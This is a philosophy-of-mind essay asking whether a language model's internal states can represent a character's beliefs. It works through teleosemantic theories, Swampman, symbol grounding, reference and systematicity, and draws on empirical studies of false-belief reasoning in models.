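On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates Fodor's objection with a woman called Joan. Cats usually cause her to believe that a cat is present, but one day a small fox causes the same belief. The theory implies that the belief's content is "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is not mistaken. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so no belief could ever be false.

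Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and appealing to correlation does not solve it. As Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes, for any state R and any two conditions C₁ and C₂,

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R).

Suppose a network is in state R in 100 stories. In 90 of them, Anna believes that the cup is blue. In the other ten, she watched through a glass door as Ben painted it red, and the network missed this. "Anna believes it is blue" is true in 90% of the stories, while "Anna believes it is blue, or she watched through a glass door" is true in all of them. A theory that took R's content to be whatever R correlates with most strongly would therefore imply that the network is never mistaken about Anna.

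*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the same objection to inferring what models represent from similarities between their activations. It cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many previously reported similarities disappeared.

Harding's criteria include the possibility of misrepresentation. Functions allow for it because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, since earlier glands did so, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. Similarly, a state could have the function of corresponding to Anna's belief and still misrepresent it.

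### How a beaver's splash gets its meaning

Millikan's theory treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, which selection or learning has fitted to work together. Her examples include beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory finds the content of the splash roughly as follows:

1. *Identify the producer and the consumer.* One beaver splashes, and the beavers nearby dive.
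2. *Find the past effect that explains why such consumers still exist.* Diving took beavers out of danger.
3. *Ask what the signal had to correspond to for the response to have this effect in the usual way.* There had to be danger near the splash at that time.
4. *Take that condition as the content.* A splash at place l and time t means that there is danger at l at t.

A beaver that splashes at a falling branch has therefore raised a false alarm. False alarms may be common, as long as enough past alarms were true to make diving worthwhile.

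The rule also gives a meaning to splashes in ponds where no beaver has splashed before. This matters for a network because its activations for Anna's story may be new, and so have no history of their own. Millikan allows a new item to get its function from the mechanism that produced it, and the network's weights do have a history.

In a network, the producer would be the layers that process the story, and the consumer would be the later layers that answer questions about it. If the later layers did well in training because the state matched what characters believed, then the state represents what Anna believes. Producer and consumer are hard to separate in a transformer, because nearly every layer uses the output of earlier layers and adds something for later ones.

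Critics object that the theory makes contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from catching an infected fly, so the theory may imply that its state means "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system would need some sign of infection to respond to, and it has none.

### What the frog's state represents

The frog is the standard example in this literature. In the philosophers' simplified version, a small, dark, moving thing excites a cell in the frog's visual system, and the frog flicks out its tongue. The thing is usually a fly, but frogs also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire.

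For Millikan, the state means that there is frog food at a certain place, because food kept the frog's ancestors alive. Snapping at the pellet is then an error. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the state represents the cause that the visual system was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutrition, so they could not have been selected for responding to it. On her view the state means "something small, dark and moving", and the frog is right about the pellet. The frog would be wrong if, after brain damage, it snapped at an experimenter's hand.

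For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold, given the state and normal background circumstances. Nothing can indicate what is not so, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it. Dretske saw a difficulty in certain bacteria that avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they then misrepresent, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, they do not. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature represents something definite in its surroundings only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of cues could be the content instead. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

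David Papineau first defined a desire's content as the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, such as getting food. He then defined a belief's content as the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires involved. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the relevant belief is that there is food in the fridge. No action rests on a single belief, so Papineau applied the rule to sets of beliefs and worked out each belief's content by comparing the sets that include it.

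These theories also differ about belief attribution. A network that reads about Anna encounters only words, not her beliefs. Neander meant her theory for perception, but if we extended it to this case, the network's state would represent the word patterns that training made it respond to. Millikan could say that the state represents Anna's belief, if that is what made the network's answers successful. Dretske might ask whether the network could learn new ways of finding out what Anna believes, for example from her side of a phone call. Papineau would first ask whether the network has desires.

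### Shea's account of tasks

Shea drops the requirement of a separate consumer and starts with what the whole system does. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- The system produces it because of natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to its own survival as an organism, or because someone designed the system to do so.

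An inner state then represents a condition if a relation between the two, such as correlation or structural correspondence, directly explains how the system achieves these outcomes. The robustness requirement excludes the firing pin of a gun, which always moves in response to the same push.

One of his examples is a machine that moves along a line. An inner register r tracks its position, t holds a target position, and the difference δ = t − r drives the wheels until it reaches zero. The target changes at random until the machine happens to reach a power source, and then it stays fixed. From then on, returning to the power source is a task function, because having reached it before explains why the machine goes there now. If the power source is at position 10 and dirt on a sensor makes r read 3 too high, the machine will stop at position 7, where r is 10 and δ is zero. It has misrepresented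 its position, which explains why it gets no power.

Shea uses the word "directly" to decide how far out into the world a state's content reaches. The frog's state correlates with both a fly and a pattern of light on the retina. But the frog's task is to catch flies, and the pattern of light helps with that only because it correlates with flies. The state therefore represents the fly. Shea thinks that, for such a simple system, it should remain open whether the state means "fly" or "flying nutritious object".

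He offers the account only for states below the level of beliefs and conscious thoughts. A network could meet his conditions for representing Anna's belief without believing anything itself.

### What each kind of training favours

A language model's training usually begins with next-word prediction. At each position, the error is

L = −ln p(w),

where p(w) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then moves each weight θ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

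θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where η sets the size of the step. If a story continues "Anna thinks the cup is blue" and the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. At 0.9 it would be 0.11. As Williams points out, training of this kind rewards probable text, so if a writer confused two characters, it favours the confusion.

In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater who has followed the story will prefer the answer that gets Anna's belief right, but may also prefer a confident or flattering one. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), consider this stage as a possible source of functions that concern the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) summarises their idea as raters in effect asking the model to align its outputs with how things are.

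Preference tuning often uses reinforcement learning with raters' judgement as the reward, but a program can also set the reward by checking a result. For example, a model might play a game that gives it a point each time it correctly predicts where another player will search. Training then reinforces the predictions that scored, however the model words them. This favours states that track the other player's beliefs, unless something simpler predicts the searches equally well.

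Goldstein and Levinstein argue that gradient descent counts as selection, because weights that reduce error persist much as useful traits do. Mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in a useful direction, but they consider this difference irrelevant, since in both cases there is a goal and a difference between pursuing it normally and abnormally. Natural selection also works on a population of competitors, while gradient descent works on a single network. That hardly matters either, since most teleosemantic theories already accept learning within one individual as a source of functions.

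It is harder to say whether next-word prediction is the right kind of learning. Shea distinguishes between learning from feedback and learning that only picks up patterns in the input, as in classical conditioning. A new association learned in the second way has only the vague function of tracking something useful until it guides behaviour that feedback then reinforces. A sceptic could say the same of a model that has only learned to continue text, because it has not yet done anything with what it learned. But the model does produce probabilities, and training uses its errors to correct them. Since Shea counts near misses and bad results as feedback, next-word prediction seems to qualify as learning from feedback, though the feedback is about words.

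Later training can change a state's function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings whose function was flight, and some theorists count only recent selection to allow for such cases. If preference tuning or reinforcement learning gave an old state a new function, the new function would presumably determine its content.

### Three possible functions for one state

Suppose researchers find a state that holds "blue" when a network reads about Anna. Its function might be to track what she believes, the colour she last saw, or the word that tends to follow "Anna thinks the cup is". In the usual story all three are "blue". A network trained only on such stories would resemble Fodor's imagined frog, which lives where flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving, because in both cases the things the state might represent always occur together.

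Different training text would separate the three:

| What the training text contains | What Anna believes | The colour she last saw | The word that comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sees a blue cup and leaves, and Ben paints it red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same, but Ben phones to say that it is now green, and she trusts him | Green | Blue | Green |
| A transcript in which a three-year-old hears the first story and says that Anna thinks the cup is red | Blue | Blue | Red |

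Phone calls need not be common to make a difference. Let the network give its favoured colour a probability of 0.9, and let the right colour get 0.05 whenever it favours a wrong one. If it tracks beliefs, its average error is 0.105. If it tracks last sightings and one story in a hundred contains a phone call, its average error is

0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 3.00 ≈ 0.134,

which is more than a quarter higher. Training would therefore push it towards tracking beliefs.

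The transcript distinguishes tracking belief from predicting the next word. Next-word prediction rewards "red" there, whereas a rater who knows the story would reward "blue". A task in which the model has to give a real person the cup she means would also distinguish the two. If Anna asks for the green cup after Ben's call, the model should hand her the red one.

On these theories, testing a finished network cannot settle what its states represent. If the network reads about the phone call and answers "blue", it could be wrong about what Anna believes or right about what she last saw. Which it is depends on what the network learned from, and no interchange intervention can reveal that. Researchers could train one small network on stories with phone calls and another on stories without them. Even if both had a state that behaved identically in ordinary stories, the two states might differ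 in content.

Shea thinks Fodor's frog is less of a problem than it looks. Selection is a causal process, and the frog's ancestors survived because what they caught was food, not because it was small and dark. One could argue similarly that writers put "blue" after "Anna thinks" because they took her to believe it, and that what she last saw mattered only as their reason for thinking so. This favours the view that the state represents what Anna believes rather than what she last saw, even if no training story has her learn something by phone.

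The same reasoning also supports the third candidate. The error fell because the right word became more probable, and the most direct explanation seems to be that the state tracked the word. The frog's task concerns a fly in the world, while the task in next-word prediction concerns text. If we apply Shea's demand for a direct explanation strictly, a state that only supplies the word after "Anna thinks" is probably about that word.

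The case that the state represents Anna's belief is stronger if the state also helps to predict which cup she will reach for, what she will tell Ben and whether the red cup will surprise her. Different words come next in each case, so the state can't be tracking a single word. Someone could still list all the word patterns involved, but Shea holds that arbitrary lists of conditions make poor causal explanations. The state's match with Anna's belief would explain all the successes together. This argument fails if the network uses a separate method for each kind of question. Shea makes a related remark about people, whose concepts of hoping and wanting can pick out different but closely related states partly because people use them so widely, both to understand others and to plan for themselves.

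### Swampman and copied networks

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact physical replica of him. Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But the replica, known as Swampman, has no history of selection or learning, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs about Davidson's friends or anything else. Many people find this hard to accept.

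Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, just as someone in 1700 would have been wrong to think that there could be water without H₂O. Papineau replies that the intuition may be correct but does not matter, because his theory is about what representation is in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Schulte objects that a theory of what representation consists in cannot allow exceptions, even in imaginary cases. Shea accepts that Swampman at first has no contentful states of the simple kind his account covers, but thinks Swampman would soon acquire them, as he learned from the results of his actions and those results helped keep him alive.

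Landau and Keren think Shea's answer also removes an obstacle for language models, which did not evolve. Copies of a trained model differ from Swampman because they have their weights as a result of the original's training. It seems reasonable to say that the copies inherit the original's functions, as a heart gets its function from the hearts of earlier generations. The network equivalent of Swampman would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained model's. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is less than one in 10 to the power of 38 billion.

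Edited networks are a more realistic example of how a system's history can affect what its states represent. Shea imagines a system that reliably catches moving objects until a chance alteration makes it reliably knock them aside. If only its present tendencies counted, the altered system would be succeeding at a new task, but given its history of catching objects, it is failing at the old one because it misrepresents where they are going. When Steele, Wen and Han removed the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B, the model tended to name the cup's real colour when asked about Anna's belief. Given its history, the model was wrong about her. Another network might compute in exactly the same way because its trainers had rewarded it for naming real colours, and the same answer would then be correct about the cup.

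If an engineer edits a model on purpose, Shea would say that the edit gives the model a new function by design. The model's content would then depend on what the engineer intended, so Shea does not use such cases to explain where content ultimately comes from. Feedback after the edit could give the model functions that no longer depend on the engineer.

Two networks that will always give the same answers could therefore differ in whether they attribute beliefs, and a dispositionalist will take this as a good reason to reject these theories. Shea replies that without a history, nothing makes one outcome a success and another a failure, so there is nothing for content to explain. This is convincing for a machine that moves along a line, but much less so for a replica of Davidson who can discuss his own mistakes.

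## Whether meaning learned from text alone belongs to the system

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and people read its answers. Even if one of its states had the right structure and history, that state might mean "Anna believes that the cup is blue" only to those people. The same sentence could appear in a novel, and nobody thinks the page attributes a belief to anyone.

### Original and derived intentionality

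Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. In the early 1980s John Haugeland distinguished original intentionality, which a state has in its own right, from derivative intentionality, which a thing has because people give it a meaning. Smoke signals and ink marks have derivative intentionality. If nobody had ever used or read English, the shapes "the cup is blue" on a note would be only a pattern of ink.

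John Searle drew much the same distinction and applied it to computers. In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following an English rulebook for matching symbols to symbols. The people outside find his replies sensible, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that any meaning in a computer's symbols comes from its programmers and users.

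Applied to belief attribution, the objection runs as follows:

1. The words a language model reads and writes mean something because people use them to mean it.
2. The model's inner states have no connection with cups, colours or people except through those words.
3. So whatever its states mean, they mean only derivatively.
4. A system attributes a belief to someone only if the meaning of its state is original.

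Dennett rejects the distinction that the fourth step relies on. Most of those who defend language models dispute the third.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the second step its best-known form, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other strings of shapes, never to a thing in the world. Harnad asked how a system in this position could have meanings of its own, rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

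He proposed connecting some of the symbols to perception. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. The meaning of "zebra" depends on the meanings of "horse" and "stripes", which depend on what she can see.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They treated meaning as a relation

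M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what someone intends to communicate with it. Most such intentions concern something outside language. A model trained only on text sees many examples of e and none of i, so Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn M.

They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the two. It manages small talk, but when the other person describes a catapult she has built from coconuts, it can only send vague praise. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

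Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar plea for help with a bear attack, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They were trained on far more text than the two people's small talk available to the octopus, including a great deal about bears, so the octopus story no longer predicts how such systems fail. It could still be right about meaning, since the man in Searle's Chinese room also gives good answers and, Searle argues, doesn't understand Chinese.

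### The vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett argued that human meaning is derived too. His example is an American vending machine that goes into a state, Q, whenever it accepts a coin. Its makers built it to accept US quarters, so Q means "this is a quarter". If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts the machine in Q, the machine has made a mistake.

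Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same effect on its mechanism, and its new owner uses it to collect those coins. Q now means "this is a quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed. A US quarter that sets off Q is now the equivalent of a slug.

Most people accept that a vending machine's states have only derived meaning, but assume that their own thoughts are different. Dennett asks them to imagine building a robot to look after the capsule in which they will sleep until the twenty-fifth century. Because they cannot foresee the dangers, they let the robot form its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot's states mean something only because its owner built it for a purpose. Dennett argues that if the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours, because people are "survival machines" for their genes, in Richard Dawkins's phrase,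 and natural selection shaped their inner states because those states served the genes.

The argument depends on treating natural selection like an engineer. Selection has no purposes and interprets nothing, so human thoughts cannot get their meaning from it in the way that a note on the fridge gets its meaning from its writer. An opponent can therefore say that human intentionality is original even though it has a history. The same can be said of a network, because training also shaped its states without anyone deciding what each of them should mean. Searle avoids the dilemma by denying that functions give anything meaning. In his view, functions exist only relative to an observer's interests, and brains produce intentionality through their biology. This makes it hard to explain how neurons produce intentionality and why nothing else could.

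### From the world to text to a network

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that having meaning differs from merely receiving it from interpreters. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in a journal in February 2026, argues that some language models, even ones trained only on text, have meaning of their own. It distinguishes five things that people call grounding. Four of them connect a representation to sensory states, other words, speakers' shared understanding or a body of stored knowledge, and each of these leads to further representations whose meaning also needs explaining. Only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, ends the regress that Harnad illustrated with a dictionary.

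Their argument has three premises:

- A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if selection or learning favoured the state because it did.
- Text carries information about the world because the people who write it live there, so the states of a model trained on text can carry that information too.
- Training on people's ratings rewards accurate answers, so it favours states that carry information about how things are.

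In support of the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people's thoughts about it are about uranium. They learned of it from others, who may have learned of it the same way. A model would be one more link in this chain. Its states depend on people for the origin of their meaning, but it does not follow that they depend on someone interpreting them to keep that meaning. This is a good reply to the third step of the objection, which infers the second kind of dependence from the first.

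Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, answered that not every word can be grounded indirectly. His group had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a person has to learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling things. Blind people learn a great deal about colours from what others tell them, and he thinks they can do so because their own experience lets them understand what they are told. Someone who reads about uranium has likewise handled metal and stones. Harnad admits that he only skimmed the paper he was answering, but his objection is serious. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves, in a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call a model's complete reliance on other people's contact with the world a substantial difference from the biological case.

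Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that adding senses would solve the problem. They imagine millions of people wearing implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict how such recordings continue. The network's word for "apple" would have rich links to the look and feel of apples. But the network would have been trained only on recordings of other people's contact with the world, as a language model is trained on their words. They conclude that links to sensory data are different from reference, and that a model trained to match pictures with captions may have a weaker claim to reference than a text-only model whose later training rewarded truth. Harnad wants a system that itself recognises and handles apples, which neither the recordings nor the pictures supply.

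Coelho Mollo and Millière's third premise seems the weakest. Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so the states that training favours might have the function of matching raters' opinions. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their summary, compares a language model with an industrial controller, which people also adjust until they are satisfied with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that if raters usually recognise a true answer, then its truth helps explain the reward. How often raters do so is an empirical question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the only kind of grounding that matters here but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

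The raters can contribute less about Anna's belief than about uranium. They can look up facts about uranium, but all they know about Anna comes from the text of her story, which the model also has.

### Borrowing reference from a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen asked a narrower question and relied on externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart and he was using their word. Saul Kripke observed that people who know only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and have even that wrong, still refer to Peano when they use his name. A history of use connects the name to him, and later speakers join that history.

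If reference works this way, a speaker can refer to a thing without having perceived it or knowing much about it. A language model's words share this history, since the model learned them from people who were using them to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast this with marks that ants happen to leave in the sand in the shape of a sentence, which refer to nothing because they have no such history.

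The weakest premise here is that a language model joins the history of a word's use in the way speakers do. A causal connection to that history is not enough, since a photocopier has one too. Putnam may differ from the photocopier in having an intention, however slight, to use "elm" as others use it, and whether a model has any intentions is about as controversial as whether it attributes beliefs.

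Even if the argument succeeded, it would give a representationalist only part of what she needs, because it concerns words. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish whether a speaker's words have meaning from whether the speaker has a mind, using the example of someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. He has a mind whether or not the sentences mean anything when he says them. Conversely, the words "Anna thinks the cup is blue" in a model's answer could refer to cups and blueness, as they do in a printed book, while no state inside the model represents Anna as believing anything. To extend the argument to inner states, one would have to add that a state can inherit its reference from the word whose use it controls.

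### Inferring what lies behind the text

Goldstein and Levinstein start from theories on which a state is about cats only if cats cause it in the right way. A model's activations for "cat" come from text about cats, and cats caused much of that text, so a long causal chain links cats to the activations. They add that a causal theory has to allow indirect connections anyway, such as the one between a barometer's reading and a coming storm, which share a cause.

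A sentence about a belief can be related to that belief as a barometer reading is related to a storm, through a common cause. Suppose a journalist writes that a minister believes a bridge is safe. The minister's belief may not have caused the sentence, because the journalist may have known that the minister had read a reassuring report and inferred the belief from that. In that case, the report led to both the belief and the sentence.

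They next consider the octopus and decline to say whether it represents the catapult. On their reading of the story, the octopus can predict who will say what about the catapult, so it carries information about the catapult. But it is unclear whether the octopus has inner states with the structure of a catapult, whether any such states affect its predictions, or whether any kind of selection favoured them for tracking catapults.

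Their main reply is that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages. Physicists learned about invisible particles by asking what would explain what they could see. A model that reads millions of stories and letters might predict text best by representing writers, the people they write about, and what those people want and think.

The weakest premise is that language models actually do something like this, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that direct evidence for explicit hypotheses is limited. They cite a 2024 study in which Adam Shai and others trained transformers on sequences produced by a hidden process. The process moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol each time. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols could calculate the probability of each hidden state at any moment. Shai's team found these probabilities laid out geometrically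 in the transformers' residual stream.

A network can recover the structure of a process it never observes, but the structure alone does not determine which process that is. Any two processes that emit symbols with the same probabilities would train the network identically, even if one were a series of dice rolls and the other a person changing her mind. This raises Newman's problem about structure again, so the network's causal history has to determine which process its states are about.

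Goldstein and Levinstein also call the whole objection fragile because many current models take in images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that pictures are not enough, and pictures make particularly little difference with belief. A photograph of Anna leaving the kitchen shows her coat and the blue cup on the table, but not what she thinks about the cup.

### Learning about belief from talk

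Nobody can see a belief, so "believe" need not be among the 1,000 words that, on Harnad's account, need contact with their referents. A child might learn it partly from what people say, for instance from hearing that Grandma thinks it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday. If so, language models have had access to one of the main sources of the human concept.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found evidence for this in Nicaragua, where deaf people had no common sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils created one, and younger children who joined later made it richer. In a study published in 2009, Pyers and Senghas followed adult and adolescent signers over two years. They recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states, and gave them a false-belief task that required little language.

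Despite decades of social experience, adults who had learned the early form of the language as children produced few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false belief. Over the two years, some of them developed their language further, and their understanding of false belief developed with it. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not.

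The study's sample was small, and the signers who picked up new signs may also have spent more time with people who could teach them about mistakes. The study also leaves open whether language alone would be enough, since the signers could see other people's faces and had been wrong about things themselves. A text-only model has only language, so its performance shows how much can be learned without those experiences.

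Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured this with 41 models whose weights are public, from 14 million to 32 billion weights in size. They used 192 short variations on the Sally-Anne story, in half of which the character sees the object move from the first place to the second. The passages varied which place came first and which came last, and ended either with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two places:

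log odds = ln p(first place) − ln p(second place).

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log odds of "box" over "basket" are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character knew about the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with about 82.7% for the 613 people, who each completed one passage. One of the best was OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, a base model, so its score can't be due to training on human ratings. Trott and colleagues also used each model's log odds to predict people's individual answers. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for every model, so no model fully accounted for people's answers.

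Both people and models chose the first place more often when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for", whatever the character had seen. This is probably because "John thinks it is in the box" hints that it isn't, since a speaker who agreed with John would normally just say where it is. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of text could in principle explain people's response to the word "thinks", but not how strongly they respond to what a character knows.

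The second half of this conclusion may not last. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their makers do not disclose how they trained them. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, so on that trend a model ten times as large as the best one would match people. But the trend is loose, and the largest OLMo did worse than the one with 13 billion weights. The models were also trained on vastly more language than any of the people had encountered. Something other than the amount of language helps people learn about belief so quickly, and Trott and colleagues mention contact with the world, social interaction and innate constraints as candidates.

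This weakens one argument that a model's state can't mean "believes", namely that text contains too little to teach anyone how beliefs work, but it doesn't settle whether the state does mean that. A system that had learned about belief from text would also need the other concepts in an attribution. "Anna believes that the cup is blue" involves cups and the colour blue, and Harnad would want those words to be grounded in something other than language.

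### Attributions to people who do not exist

Anna doesn't exist, so her belief can't cause anyone's states, and no state can carry information about it. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's first premise, then, no state could be about Anna's belief, however the system learned. But Sally, the character in the 1985 false-belief test, was a doll. If attributions to fictional characters don't count, the children who took that test didn't attribute a belief to anyone either.

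A state can represent someone as a believer even if she does not exist. Nelson Goodman pointed out that a painting can be a unicorn-picture although there are no unicorns. Similarly, a state could represent a woman, Anna, as believing that a cup is blue even if there is no Anna. Its general parts, for believing, for cups and for blue, would still need to get their meaning from somewhere, but the part for Anna could be little more than a placeholder. Training text includes letters, biographies and court reports, which are about what real people believed. If a network uses the same mechanism for Anna as for the people in those texts, its state for believing would have the same meaning in both cases. Novels also help, because writers give their characters beliefs that work like real ones.

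The attribution is then correct if it matches what is true in the story. David Lewis proposed in 1978 that, roughly, something is true in a story if it would be true were the story told as known fact. Most of what is true in a story comes from the text, and the rest from how the world generally is. Readers assume that Anna's memory is normal, for example, although this isn't stated in the cup story. A model trained only on text can read every word there is about Anna, so it is in a much better position with her than with uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière say something similar about board games such as Othello.

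A model may also invent a character. When it writes about a woman named Dina whom nobody has mentioned before, the name cannot get its reference from earlier speakers. In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald called this the novel reference problem and argued that it is difficult for anyone who regards language models as something like libraries, which pass on other people's meanings without adding any. Either "Dina" refers to a character only once a reader takes it to, or the model did something in introducing the name that a library cannot do.

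Users also ask about real people. Suppose a user tells a model that his sister Anna saw a blue cup and left before he painted it red, then asks what color she thinks it is now. The model's activations could be nearly identical to those for the story. But Anna has a real belief that the answer can get right or wrong, and a chain leads from her, through what her brother knows and types, to the model's answer. If he has forgotten that she saw the red cup through the window, "blue" is wrong, even though it fits everything he wrote.

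## Attributions must recombine: new people, new contents, beliefs about beliefs

Suppose a state inside a network means that Anna believes the cup is blue, but the network cannot represent Ben as believing this, or Anna as believing anything else. The state would be like a smoke alarm, which can signal only one sort of event. Most representationalists would hesitate to call this belief attribution. If a system can represent Anna as believing that the cup is blue and Ben as believing that the door is locked, they expect it to be able to represent Anna and Ben with those beliefs swapped.

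### Evans's condition and Fodor and Pylyshyn's observation

Gareth Evans, who invented the language of 100 sentences, made this a condition on having thoughts at all. In *The Varieties of Reference*, which appeared in 1982, after his death, he held that someone who can think that John is happy must also be able to think that John is bald, provided they know what it is to be bald. In general,

if S can think that a is F, and S can think that b is G, then S can think that a is G.

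Philosophers call this the generality constraint. Evans added that the property must be of a suitable sort for the object, so S need not be able to think that John is a prime number.

In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar claim about actual minds, observing that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity and argued that the best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, these parts must be able to form compounds whose meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared thought without such parts to a language learned from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that the cat is on the mat without knowing how to say that the mat is on the cat.

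If an animal could think that a leopard is chasing a baboon but not that a baboon is chasing a leopard, Fodor and Pylyshyn would see a surprising exception to a psychological generalisation. Evans would conclude that the animal never had the first thought, or at least that the thought was not made of concepts. He described thinking about John as an ability that someone uses in every thought about John, and did not want to commit himself to inner symbols. So a representationalist can appeal to Evans to deny credit to a system that can make only one attribution, but needs something like Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to say what the system's inner states must be like.

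For belief attribution, the demand becomes:

if S can represent that p, and S can represent Anna as believing something, then S can represent Anna as believing that p.

Since p can itself be an attribution, such as "Ben believes that the cup is blue", the rule also covers beliefs about beliefs.

### Three hundred attributions from 28 parts

Take a system that can deal with 5 people, 3 attitudes (believing, wanting and pretending) and 20 contents. It should be able to represent

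5 × 3 × 20 = 300 attributions.

It needs only 28 parts to do this, plus a way of combining them. If any attribution can also serve as a content, as in "Ben wants Anna to believe that the cup is blue", there are 15 × 300 = 4,500 attributions with two levels and 67,500 with three. With d levels there are 15ᵈ × 20, and the rule sets no limit on d. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite case of a street light, which has three signals and no way of making a fourth.

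The demand concerns what the system can represent, so the system may get many of the 67,500 wrong and need never represent more than a few at a time. But it could not learn them one by one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes the same point about grammar. A network with a separate concept for every word in every position that the word can occupy would need far too many concepts.

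### Holding combinations back

Researchers can test for recombination by keeping some combinations out of a network's training. They might train a small network on 240 of the 300 attributions, with each person, attitude and content appearing at least once, and test it on the other 60. A network with a separate state for each attribution would have no state for those 60. If the researchers asked it what Dina believes in one of those cases, it could only guess among the 20 contents and would be right about 5% of the time.

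Neural networks have often done badly on such tests. In a 2020 experiment, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object (described in McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026).

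Nobody can control a large language model's training text well enough to be sure that a combination is new. Invented names and objects help, because the training text can't contain anything about them.

A network can pass a held-out test without representing any beliefs. A network that followed the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" would handle new pairs of people and objects correctly, because the rule works for any person and any object.

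### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for networks

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the view that networks of simple units explain thinking without inner symbols, faces a dilemma. A network might have one unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John". Either unit could exist without the other, so a network with both has them only because someone wired or trained it that way, and human systematicity remains unexplained. Alternatively, the network might contain symbols with parts, and processes that respond to how the parts are arranged. It would then be systematic, but it would only be a way of building a symbol system, as transistors are a way of building a word processor, and psychologists could ignore it.

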